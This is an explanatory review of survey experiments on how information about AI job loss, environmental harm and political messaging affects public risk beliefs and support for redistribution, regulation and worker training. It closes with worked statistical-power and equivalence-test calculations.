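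Golin and Rauh found much the same when they estimated the effects of good and bad news separately. Mildly bad news raised support for redistribution by 0.12 SD, and very bad news, a figure at least 50 points above the person's guess, raised it by 0.34 SD. Good news had no systematic effect. On a second index, covering government spending on adult training and income support for the poor, very bad news raised support by 0.29 SD and very good news lowered it by 0.25 SD. People gave these answers despite being told that the government would have to cut other spending to pay for the programmes.

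Very bad news raised the average income tax rate that people preferred by four percentage points. It also raised their preferred basic income by 77 log points, which would mean slightly more than doubling it if everyone had raised their figure by the same proportion. But a log scale gives great weight to people who start from zero. Going from no basic income to $1,000 a month counts as a rise of about 690 log points, so the average rise would be the same if 11% of people made that change and nobody else changed their answer.

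These effects are evidence against a general rule that warnings about job loss leave policy support unchanged, but their size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for ω runs from about 0.01 to 0.43 SD on the redistribution index and from about −0.02 to 0.46 SD on the spending index. The comparison between good and bad news is also weaker because Golin and Rauh randomised who saw a figure, but whether it was good or bad news depended on the person's earlier guess. People who guess low may respond differently to information for other reasons, such as greater confidence in their skills.

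The information changed people's personal plans less than their views of government. It did not affect their intentions to retrain or change occupation, but very bad news raised their stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union by nine percentage points. This suggests that workers looked to the state and unions for protection more than to their own efforts.

The experiment also gives some idea of how far a poll might exaggerate the effect of fear. Workers who were certain they would lose their jobs scored 0.87 SD higher on the redistribution index than otherwise similar workers who saw no risk. Showing people a figure 100 points above their guess raised the index by only about a quarter as much. People may not have fully believed the figure, but Golin and Rauh's outcomes do not include a second estimate of personal risk that could confirm this. The two results would agree if workers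 moved their estimates a quarter of the way towards the figure, but if they moved them all the way, most of the correlation would have to come from other differences between fearful and confident workers.

Personal relevance could explain why Golin and Rauh found an effect on policy support where Menon and Zhang did not. Golin and Rauh cite a 2022 experiment by Ladreit in which information about automation in the whole economy changed people's view of the overall risk, but changed neither their view of the risk to their own occupation nor their policy preferences. This fits the risk-insurance model, since a person whose own job seems safe has no new reason to want insurance. Self-interest is probably not the only influence, since emphasizing fairness raised support for redistribution in work by Jeffrey that Golin and Rauh also cite.

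The two sets of results may not conflict. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the average effect of seeing a figure was about 0.06 SD, because much of the news was good or only mildly bad. Menon and Zhang's experiment would probably have missed an effect that small. Menon and Zhang also showed everyone the same three forecasts. Some people may already have expected automation sooner than the stated date and others later, so some of the effects could have offset each other.

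### Does reassurance reduce demand for policy?

If fear of job loss creates demand for protection, easing that fear should reduce the demand. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested this in early 2019 with 5,147 people in the American and German labour forces. One group read that digital technologies do not necessarily reduce employment, because they can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited a study of 17 advanced economies in which robots had not reduced total hours worked. Another group read that new technologies shift work from less skilled to more skilled people. The control group read neither.

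The text on skills changed little, perhaps because around 90% of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally. The reassuring text lowered concern about rising unemployment by about 0.15 SD but did not significantly reduce people's concern about their own jobs. Arntz and colleagues questioned 2,225 of the American respondents again four weeks later and found no sign that beliefs had returned to where they started.

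The survey included 15 questions about policies to redistribute income, reduce poverty, support people who lose their jobs and help them back into work. Demand for these policies did not change on average. This is stronger evidence of a gap between concern and demand for policy than Menon and Zhang's result, because the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD. If demand had fallen by as much as concern about unemployment, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it.

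Results differed between people who began with different views, which the average does not show. Arntz and colleagues grouped people by their answers to a question asked before the experiment. Those they called pessimists thought technological progress would lower the value of human work, optimists thought it would raise it, and neutrals thought it would leave it largely unaffected.

| View before reading | Concern about rising unemployment | Demand for policy |
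|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | Fell | No change |
| Neutrals | Fell | Rose somewhat |
| Optimists | No change | Fell |

Demand for policy fell only among optimists, whose concern about unemployment did not change. Pessimists became less concerned about unemployment, but their demand for policy stayed the same. If concern about unemployment drove demand for policy, demand should have fallen most among pessimists.

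Optimists did change other beliefs after reading the text, finding digitalisation more desirable and worrying less about its effects on skilled workers. Their demand for policy may have changed with these beliefs, which an experiment that measured only fear of unemployment would have missed. Arntz and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the rise among neutrals. People who had thought automation too big a problem for any policy to solve may have become more hopeful that policy could help. Neutrals may also have become more concerned about inequality, although that change was not statistically significant.

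Both explanations are speculative, and these comparisons are less reliable than the overall result. Arntz and colleagues note that an experiment needs at least 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and that their subgroups are usually smaller.

### Environmental harm

Experiments on AI and the environment have changed beliefs much more. Brodeur and colleagues assigned Americans to read nothing, a text about how AI can save energy in buildings and help monitor the environment, or a text about AI's electricity use and carbon emissions. They measured beliefs about AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and how likely participants were to support each policy on a similar scale from very unlikely to very likely.

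| | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

All the policy effects are in the expected direction, but support for regulation changed by only about a fifth as many points as the belief did. This ratio is similar for the two messages, which suggests that alarm is no worse than reassurance at changing views on regulation. It is also close to the ratio in the *Science Communication* experiment, which was about a quarter.

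The effects on support for regulation are less certain than those on belief. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect in advance, so they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In these tests, the negative message significantly raised support for regulation (p = 0.027), but the drop after the positive message was not significant (p = 0.069). Neither effect would be significant at the 5% level in the more usual two-sided test. The p-value for the negative message implies a confidence interval from about zero to 11 points. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the small change, since the control group averaged 42 on a scale that went up to 100.

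The difference between regulation and subsidies is informative because the same people answered both questions after reading the same text. In points, the positive message raised support for subsidies three-quarters as much as it raised the belief. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this message was about energy use in buildings and that the subsidy was for heating and cooling systems. So readers had just learned why that policy might work. The negative message was about AI in general and did not similarly explain how regulation would reduce emissions. It lowered support for subsidies by 6.3 points, but this effect was not significant without control variables.

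People could also respond without government action, by using AI less. The negative message lowered their stated future use of AI by 9.3 points, more than it raised their support for regulation. It also increased their pessimism about AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, even though the text dealt only with the environment. As in the *Science Communication* experiment, the warning seems to have turned people against AI more than it increased their support for regulation.

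Who delivered the message made little difference. Both a scientist and a journalist changed beliefs by 20 points or more in either direction. Golin and Rauh likewise found no clear difference between figures from experts and figures from other workers. The source of a warning does not seem to explain why policy support changes so much less than belief.

### Restricting the technology or compensating its losers

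Worried workers in the Spanish survey by Gallego and colleagues wanted government to slow technology down rather than compensate those who lose out. The researchers expected this because workers may prefer keeping their jobs to receiving benefits, dislike the taxes that pay for benefits, or expect the benefits to go to other people.

A survey of 3,100 people in late 2018 included an experiment designed to make people think about technology without giving them new information. A third of the respondents answered questions about how technology at work might affect their job prospects over the next five years. The questions mentioned that technology can both destroy and create jobs. Other groups answered similar questions about trade or an environmental problem, and a control group went straight to the policy questions.

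People who had thought about technology tended to be more supportive of slowing its adoption at work than the control group, but they supported unemployment benefits and social services about as much. Gallego and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest among people who were already worried, but they had asked only the technology group about worry. They therefore trained a machine learning model on that group's answers to predict everyone else's pessimism from traits such as age, education and political ideology. Thinking about technology raised support for slowing its adoption among the predicted pessimists but not among the predicted optimists. Neither group became more supportive of unemployment benefits or social services.

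Correlations in the same survey follow this pattern. The most worried people were 28 percentage points more supportive of slowing technology than the least worried, after accounting for their jobs and other traits.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the contrast between the two kinds of policy. Gallego and colleagues asked whether people wanted more spending on unemployment benefits "if it means raising taxes", and they also mentioned taxes when asking about social services. They mentioned no cost when asking about slowing technology, although slower adoption could mean lower wages and higher prices. A fair comparison would include the costs of both policies or of neither.

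In the control group, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of technology and fewer than 5% wanted to slow it down. Much of the increase in support for slowing adoption may therefore come from people who became less eager to speed it up, which is a change in policy views but not a demand for restrictions.

Anelli and co-authors found a similar contrast in 2025 with a more vivid treatment. Workers watched videos of a language model doing a core task of their own job. The videos raised support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution. A demonstration is harder to dismiss than a forecast, and this one, like Golin and Rauh's figures, was personal to the worker.

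Other experiments do not show the same contrast. The table sets out the results for each kind of policy.

| Experiment | Restricting or taxing the technology | Compensating or supporting workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues | Support for slowing technology rose among likely pessimists | No detectable change for unemployment benefits or social services |
| Anelli and co-authors | Support rose for an automation tax and AI regulation | No change for redistribution |
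| Menon and Zhang | No detectable change for limits on automation | No detectable change for a basic income or retraining |
| Golin and Rauh, effect of a figure 100 points above the person's guess | Preferred tax on robot income rose by 2.1 points | Preferred income tax rose by 1.9 points, and support for helping the poor by 9.5 points |
| Arntz and colleagues, effect of reassurance | No separate measure | No change on average |
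| Brodeur and colleagues, effect of the negative message | Support for regulation rose by 5.4 points on a 200-point scale | No measure |

Golin and Rauh's results are the main evidence that threats can also raise support for compensation. The preferred tax on robots rose hardly more than the preferred tax on everyone's income, and support for helping the poor clearly increased. A robot tax is also hard to classify, because it both discourages the use of machines and raises money that the government can spend on workers. The ChatGPT trial by Haslberger and colleagues, which did not test warnings, raised support for government-provided training, a way to help workers adapt.

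News about job loss does not reliably create strong demand for regulation. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people read about the effects of technology on either routine or white-collar work. The researchers expected both to raise support for regulating AI, especially among readers whose own type of job was threatened. On average, the effects on support were modest.

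Menon and Zhang's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that threats mainly raise support for restriction. If they did, support for limits on automation should have risen even as support for a basic income and retraining stayed the same.

One possible explanation is that only people who are already worried respond. In the Spanish survey, about 19% of those asked expected technology to hurt their own job prospects. If a warning raised support for restriction by 0.3 SD among a fifth of the population and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.06 SD, which Menon and Zhang would probably not have detected. But pessimism about the wider economy is much more common. Arntz and colleagues found that more than half of Americans and Germans expected digital technologies to increase unemployment, so a warning that appealed to this group should have had an effect that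 was easier to detect.

A difference between the control groups may matter more. In Spain, the control group answered no questions about technology before giving its views on policy, so the experiment measured the effect of thinking about the subject at all. Menon and Zhang asked all respondents, including the control group, to estimate when automation would take their jobs and to rate their worry in the same survey. If these questions came before the policy questions, as the order in which UC Merced lists them suggests, the control group had already been thinking about the threat. Any effect of just thinking about it would then have been the same in all four groups, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

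This would mean that bringing technology to mind raises support for slowing it, while a more alarming forecast adds little. Arntz and colleagues partly tested this by asking one group about policy before any questions on automation and another group afterwards. They found no notable difference in the answers. However, the policies they asked about mainly compensated or supported workers, and thinking about technology had no effect on support for compensation in Spain either. Their result is consistent with the explanation but does not test whether thinking about technology raises support for slowing it.

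A new experiment at Cornell University could test whether warnings about job loss change support for government action. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to randomly assign 1,500 people in June 2026 to one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace human labour, another explains how it can make workers more productive, and the third, for the control group, covers an unrelated idea in economics. Separately, half of the participants would see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions about their expectations and policy views, so the design can distinguish the effect of an argument about job loss from the effect of drawing attention to AI. Bottan and Preuss also planned separate indices for redistribution and AI regulation, to distinguish support for compensation from support for restriction.

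The trial's registry entry, dated June 2026, contains no results. With about 500 people watching each video, the margin of error for comparing two videos will be about 0.12 SD. The experiment could detect an effect as large as that of very bad news in Golin and Rauh's study, but it would probably miss one as small as their average effect. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper scheduled for April 2026, also corrects people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs, as Golin and Rauh did. It measures both economic anxiety and support for public policies, which would help show whether personal information still changes policy views now that many more workers have used AI.

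## When does policy support move without a change in risk beliefs?

People can want more from government without feeling more threatened themselves. In the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT saw no greater risk to their own jobs but became more supportive of government help for workers. Something other than fear for themselves must have changed their views, but it is less clear what.

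### What using ChatGPT changed

The polling company YouGov recruited working-age British adults who already had a ChatGPT account. Such people were unusual in mid-2023. Two-thirds of the sample were men, and almost four in five had a degree. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% never used it.

Participants edited an email, assessed two texts with opposing views on a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school entrance test. They then estimated how likely they were to lose their jobs within five years, gave their opinions of AI, and rated whether three kinds of help should be the government's responsibility.

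| Question | Control group | Effect of encouragement to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to lose job to AI, software or a robot | 19% | −2.7 points |
| Likely to lose job for lack of technological skill | 9% | +0.2 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 points |
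| Government should ensure training for everyone who wants it | 4.13 out of 5 | +0.21 |
| Government should ensure a job for everyone who wants one | 3.82 out of 5 | +0.14 |
| Government should ensure a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed | 4.03 out of 5 | +0.13 |

The effects on perceived job risk were close to zero, and their confidence intervals rule out a rise of more than about four percentage points on either question. However, four points would be a large increase from a base of 9%.

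Of the three kinds of help, only training shows a clear gain in support, of about 0.2 SD. The effects on the other two are significant only at the 10% level. In their 2024 working paper, Haslberger and colleagues described a general shift towards progressive social policy, but in the 2025 journal article they claim an effect only on "activating" policy, which helps people find work or adapt to it. The University of St.Gallen still lists job guarantees among the policies that gained support, which overstates the evidence.

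ChatGPT users also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on an eleven-point political scale. This question came right after the social policy questions, and Haslberger and colleagues suspect that some people described themselves as more left-wing to match the answers they had just given.

After people spent half an hour with a useful AI tool, their support for limiting AI fell four-fifths as much as their belief that it threatens humanity. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the ratio was about a fifth. One possible reason for the difference is that using the tool improved people's general opinion of AI, which then affected their answers to both questions.

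### Did people want help for others?

Haslberger and colleagues attribute the result to participants' concern for people who might lose from AI. They call this explanation sociotropic, meaning that people judge a policy by its effects on society as well as on themselves.

People who expect to gain might still have reasons to support helping those who lose out. They tend to be generous towards people who suffer hardship through no fault of their own. Widespread unemployment also harms people who keep their jobs. Haslberger and colleagues cite research that found rich people more supportive of redistribution in very unequal regions, because they feared crime.

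The experiment did not test this explanation directly. Haslberger and colleagues never asked participants whether they expected other people to lose their jobs, so the survey contains no measure of the concern that is supposed to have changed. They had not preregistered the explanation either. They had predicted that ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs, more negative about AI and more supportive of social policy, and only the third prediction was right. Both explanations predict more support for social policy, so that result does not favor either one.

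Participants' written answers at the end of the survey fit poorly with the idea that ChatGPT users had become more concerned about displaced workers. Haslberger and colleagues asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, and used software to sort the answers into themes. ChatGPT users wrote slightly less than the control group about job losses, retraining and income support, and slightly more about the limitations of current AI. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users may have thought large-scale help was less likely to be needed, but this makes the users' increased support for training harder to explain.

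Self-interest may also have mattered more than the averages suggest. The table below shows fear of losing a job for lack of technological skill, along with the effect of ChatGPT on support for each kind of help, in points on a five-point scale.

| Group | Fear of job loss: control group → ChatGPT group | Help for the unemployed | Guaranteed jobs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% → 10% | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.28 |
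| Women | 13% → 7% | −0.29 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| No degree | 6% → 14% | +0.30 | +0.45 | +0.19 |
| Degree | 11% → 8% | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.19 |

Support for helping the unemployed rose among men and people without a degree, whose fear also rose. It fell among women, whose fear fell, and barely changed among graduates. This is roughly what the risk-insurance model predicts. Support for training did not follow this pattern. It rose as much among graduates as among people without a degree, even though graduates had become, if anything, less afraid.

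These comparisons are fragile because only 213 participants had no degree and men's fear hardly rose. On the other question about job risk, whether AI or other technology would replace them, people without a degree became less worried, though not significantly. The safest conclusion is that support for training rose without people becoming more afraid for their own jobs, and that the evidence on unemployment support is too weak to count for or against self-interest as an explanation.

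ChatGPT's answers may have influenced people's views on social policy. One of the three tasks was about a universal basic income, and people in the treatment group could ask ChatGPT to assess the arguments for and against it. If its answers were favorable to government support, some of the increase may have come from reading them rather than from new thoughts about AI and jobs.

A planned experiment could separate some of these influences. Haslberger's *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?* describes a study of 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants will perform a task, then watch a demonstration of AI as either a co-worker or a competitor. They will also watch a video of either positive or negative expert predictions about the economy. When the demonstration and the predictions conflict, the results should show whether experience or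 information has more influence. To test concern for others, the survey would also have to ask what participants expect to happen to other workers.

### Political statements that promise a policy

Politicians who warn about a danger usually also promise to act on it, and the promise may change policy views as much as the warning does. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested such statements on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

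Three groups each read a different statement by a fictitious politician, and the control group read none. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted that jobs and wages would fall and that the benefits would be concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised policies to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the balanced version, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. In all three, the politician said that the response to AI would define the nation's character for generations.

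Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and wrote two arguments for their answer. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. All participants could later sign one of three petitions, or none. The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses in their arguments | Willing to sign a petition |
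|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The effects on demand for intervention followed the tone of the statements, as one would expect if alarm drives policy support, but their size varied by country. The pessimistic statement raised demand by 11 points in Italy, 6 in the United States and less than 3 in Germany, where the effect was not significant.

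Support for specific policies did not follow the tone of the statements. Participants could choose any number of policies from a list of nine, and every statement, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education and training. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, the optimistic and pessimistic statements each raised support for redistribution by 2.7 points. The optimistic statement raised support for education by 5.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the pessimistic one.

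Alarm cannot explain why good news and bad news had the same effect, but other features that the three statements shared might. Each statement made people think about AI as a political issue, said that the government's response mattered, and promised that there would be one. Because every statement included this promise, the experiment cannot separate the promise's effect from that of the prediction.

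A flaw like the one in the *Science Communication* experiment may also have contributed. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and some gave up, while the control group did not have to do this. The more patient people who remained might also tick more policies on a list. When Battiston and colleagues kept only those who made few mistakes on these questions, the effects of all three statements on redistribution and education grew. This fits the patience explanation, but the effects would also have grown if the statements worked best on people who read them carefully. Battiston and colleagues' main results held when they adjusted for differences in age, gender, education, income and employment, but this would not correct for a difference in patience.

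Some effects on specific policies did match the politician's promises. Support for innovation tax credits rose by more than three points after the optimistic and balanced statements, both of which promised to promote AI. Support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

These results are policy-only shifts only if risk beliefs did not change, and Battiston and colleagues measured just one such belief after people had read the statements. At the end of the survey, participants estimated their own chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years. The statements did not significantly change these estimates. Demand for intervention therefore rose without a detectable rise in perceived personal risk, much as support for training did in the ChatGPT experiment.

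The pessimistic statement probably did change some people's beliefs about other people's jobs. It argued directly that jobs would disappear, and about a third of people had not already expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked about this only before the statements, so they couldn't measure any change. The increase in arguments about job losses is consistent with a change in beliefs, but people may simply have found an old worry easier to recall.

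The effects were also strongest among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among initial pessimists, and the increase in arguments about job losses came mostly from initial optimists. This looks more like people changing their minds about AI's effects than like support for policy changing by itself. Settling the question would require a second measure of people's expectations about jobs in general, which the study lacks.

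The researchers found no sign that the statements' effects lasted. They questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. With around 750 people per group, the margin of error is about five points, so a smaller effect could have persisted undetected. The follow-up also came after an American presidential election and the collapse of the German government, which may have outweighed the effect of a short text about AI.

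The politician in these statements had no party, so we can learn little from the experiment about political cues, which are signals from a party or trusted figure about which position to take. A cue could raise support for regulation without changing anyone's view of the danger, because people may adopt the position of a source they trust. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment that could help test this. It randomly varied the source and content of messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, and measured Americans' support for regulating AI. The summary gives no results and mentions no measure of risk beliefs. Without that measure, if a trusted source raised support for regulation, we couldn't tell whether people had followed a cue or had come to see more danger.

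### Policy support and action

Battiston and colleagues also found a gap between wanting a policy and acting on it. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most but did not clearly raise willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement raised demand by four points and lowered willingness to sign by almost as much.

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition, while the estimated effect of the pessimistic statement was slightly positive. Their conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation therefore applies only to the first two. Fewer people chose the pessimistic petition after the optimistic statement, perhaps because they had become less worried, and fewer chose the optimistic petition after the balanced statement.

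Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% followed the link at the end of the survey and signed one on the petition website Change.org. Of those who did, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed the number of real signatures.

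*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did measure real signatures. In two studies involving 14,779 people, AI chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. One petition opposed facial recognition, but none was about job loss or catastrophe from AI. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also increased stated support for the petitions.

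The versions of the conversation that increased support the most were not the ones that increased signing the most. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of chatbot and instructions in the first study and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means that one did not predict the other at all and 1 means that it did so perfectly.

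These correlations come from too few versions to show that the two effects are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Sampling error in the estimated effects would also push both correlations towards zero.

In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. In both studies, the versions people said they learned more from had larger effects on support but not on signing.

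Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to the difference between persuasion and mobilisation. Support rose most among people who had not already backed the petition, while signing rose most among those who had. A warning about AI could therefore win over sceptics who take no action, or prompt existing supporters to act without changing average support. Researchers who measure only one of these outcomes can easily misjudge the effect of a campaign message.

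Behaviour can also change while policy views stay the same. In early 2023, Margalit and Raviv followed just over 1,500 American workers on an online job platform. They told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a staff member had. They also told some that they had got the better-paid task they wanted and others that they were less suited to it. In fact, everyone did the same work, rating comments by their tone.

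Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task. But when Margalit and Raviv surveyed them several days later, they were no more opposed than other workers to using algorithms in government decisions, such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. This was true even of workers whom the algorithm had supposedly rejected.

Reading about AI did change the workers' views. Some workers rated comments about the benefits of AI, some about its risks and others about fashion. Compared with those who read about fashion, workers who read about the benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read about the risks were 8 points less likely. The effects were much weaker for decisions about punishment.

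Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect an experience at work with a broader question about government. If so, a worker who resents an algorithmic manager will not necessarily want government to restrict algorithms. But support for using AI in public services differs from support for regulating companies or helping workers. The comments may also have changed policy views by changing risk beliefs, because half of them described the dangers of AI. The experiment shows that information can change policy views where experience does not, but not that this happens without a change in perceived risk.

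### Routes to policy support other than personal fear

These experiments point to four ways in which policy support could rise without people feeling more at risk. They are not equally well supported.

- **Policy content.** A message can make a particular policy more attractive by describing or promising it. The best evidence is that support for tax credits rose after the two statements that promised to promote AI but not after the pessimistic one. Such messages may also raise perceived efficacy, the belief that a policy would reduce the risk if adopted.
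- **Salience.** A message can bring AI to the front of people's minds, so that views they already hold have more influence on their answers. The Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues is the clearest test, because it gave people no new information. Salience would also explain why optimistic and pessimistic statements had similar effects on support for redistribution, and why the effects seem to have faded.
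- **Cues.** People may follow a politician or party they trust. This is the least tested route for AI. Brodeur and colleagues found that scientists and journalists had much the same influence, but neither tells people which side their own party is on.
- **Concern for others.** People may want to protect workers who are more exposed than they are. Both the ChatGPT experiment and the study by Battiston and colleagues fit this explanation, because policy support rose while perceived risk to people's own jobs did not. But neither measured what participants expected to happen to other workers after the treatment. If those expectations had become more pessimistic, policy support would have followed a risk belief after all, just not a belief about oneself.

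## How much should policy support move when risk beliefs do?

Even when policy support follows risk beliefs, support will usually change less than beliefs do, because it also depends on party, trust in government and what people think a policy would cost. A modest change in belief should therefore produce a smaller change in support, which many surveys have too few respondents to detect. This may explain part of the gap between effects on belief and effects on support.

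### The size of the expected effect

Pass-through is the change in policy support caused by one unit of change in risk belief. If a warning affects policy support only by changing risk belief, then:

effect on policy support = effect on risk belief × pass-through

Suppose a warning raises risk belief by 0.30 SD, and each one-SD increase in risk belief raises policy support by 0.20 SD. The expected effect on policy support is then 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 SD, or about three percentage points on a yes-or-no question with support near 60%. The 0.20 figure is illustrative, not an estimate from data.

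Whether a survey can detect an effect depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 1, the average of n answers has a variance of 1/n. With n people in each group, the estimated treatment effect is the difference between two such averages, so its variance is 2/n and its standard error is √(2/n). With 600 people per group, the standard error is about 0.058 SD.

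Researchers usually call an effect significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want good power, which is the chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.80 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 gets it to the cut-off, and the other 0.84 leaves a margin for bad luck, since 80% of estimates fall no further than that below the true value. Setting an effect d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

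n = 2 × (2.80 / d)²

| Outcome | True effect | People per group for 80% power | Power with 600 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk belief | 0.30 SD | 174 | Over 99% |
| Policy support | 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 18% |

Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. With 600 people per group, an effect of 0.06 SD is about one standard error, so the estimate reaches significance only if chance pushes it well above the true value.

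About four in five experiments of this size would therefore find a significant rise in risk belief but no significant rise in policy support, even though the belief affected support as assumed. The rest would overstate the effect on support, because an estimate has to exceed 0.11 SD, nearly twice the true effect, to be significant. The results of several small experiments could seem to conflict even if all had the same small true effect.

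### When do two effects really differ?

If an experiment finds a significant effect on risk belief and a non-significant effect on policy support, that does not prove that the two effects differ. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) explains the general point. A blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), illustrates it with p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. Most researchers treat p = 0.005 as very strong evidence of an effect and p = 0.2 as no evidence. But the corresponding estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a gap of only 1.53. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate. The difference is then 1.08 of its own standard errors, which gives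 a p-value of about 0.28.

In a survey experiment, the same people answer the risk and policy questions, so the standard error of the difference between the two effects depends on the correlation, r, between the two sets of answers. If both effects are in SDs, this standard error is √(2(1 − r)) times that of each effect. At r = 0.5, the multiplier is 1.

Suppose an experiment with 600 people per group finds that a warning raised risk belief by 0.15 SD and policy support by 0.06 SD. The effect on belief is significant (p = 0.009) and the effect on policy support is not (p = 0.30). But the difference between the two effects, 0.09 SD, is only 1.6 standard errors (p = 0.12), so they could be the same size.

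If belief had risen by 0.30 SD instead, the difference would be 0.24 SD and clearly significant. But policy support could still have responded to belief, since a pass-through of 0.20 predicts exactly this difference. A more useful test compares the estimated policy effect with the effect that a stated pass-through predicts. In this example, a pass-through of 0.8 predicts a policy effect of 0.24 SD, and the estimate of 0.06 SD would be strong evidence against it. A pass-through of 0.5 predicts 0.15 SD, which the experiment could not quite rule out at the 5% level.

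To show that a warning has no meaningful effect on policy support, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within those limits. With 600 people per group, the interval extends 0.095 SD on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would rule out effects of 0.10 SD but not of 0.06 SD. For an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.06 SD when the true effect is zero, each group needs about 4,760 people, slightly more than it would need to detect an effect of that size.

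Menon and Zhang's experiment on forecasts of job loss is a good test case. With the three forecasts pooled, the abstract posted by UC Merced reports a rise in concern but none in policy support. The standard error would be about 0.047 SD if the groups were equal in size. If the forecasts raised concern by 0.15 SD, in line with the modest increase that Menon and Zhang describe, the chance of finding a significant effect on policy support depends on the pass-through, meaning how much of the rise in concern carries over to support.

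| Pass-through | Expected effect on policy support | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 SD | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.075 SD | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.15 SD | 89% |

The null result is good evidence that policy support did not rise as much as concern did. It is weak evidence against support rising half as much, and almost no evidence against support rising a fifth as much. Menon and Zhang asked about several policies and found no effect on any of them. This is only somewhat stronger evidence than finding no effect on one policy, because the same people answered every question.

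If the estimated effect on a policy was exactly zero, an equivalence test would still rule out effects larger than about 0.08 SD, or four percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Such a result would support the conclusion that any average effect was small, but not that there was no effect.

The reassurance experiment by Arntz and colleagues has more statistical power but a similar limit. With a pass-through of 0.2, the 0.15 SD fall in concern about unemployment would change demand for policy by only 0.03 SD, and the experiment had roughly a 12% chance of detecting a change that small.

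### A threshold for supporting a policy

So far, the calculation has assumed that every increase in risk belief adds a little policy support. Yes-or-no decisions may work differently. The break-even reasoning from the insurance example also applies to a policy that reduces a risk. A person who weighs costs against benefits backs the policy when:

probability of the harm × share of the risk removed × loss if it happens > cost of the policy

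Suppose someone values the loss at 100 units, thinks a licensing agency would remove 20% of the risk, and puts the agency's cost at one unit. The break-even probability is 1 ÷ (0.20 × 100) = 5%.

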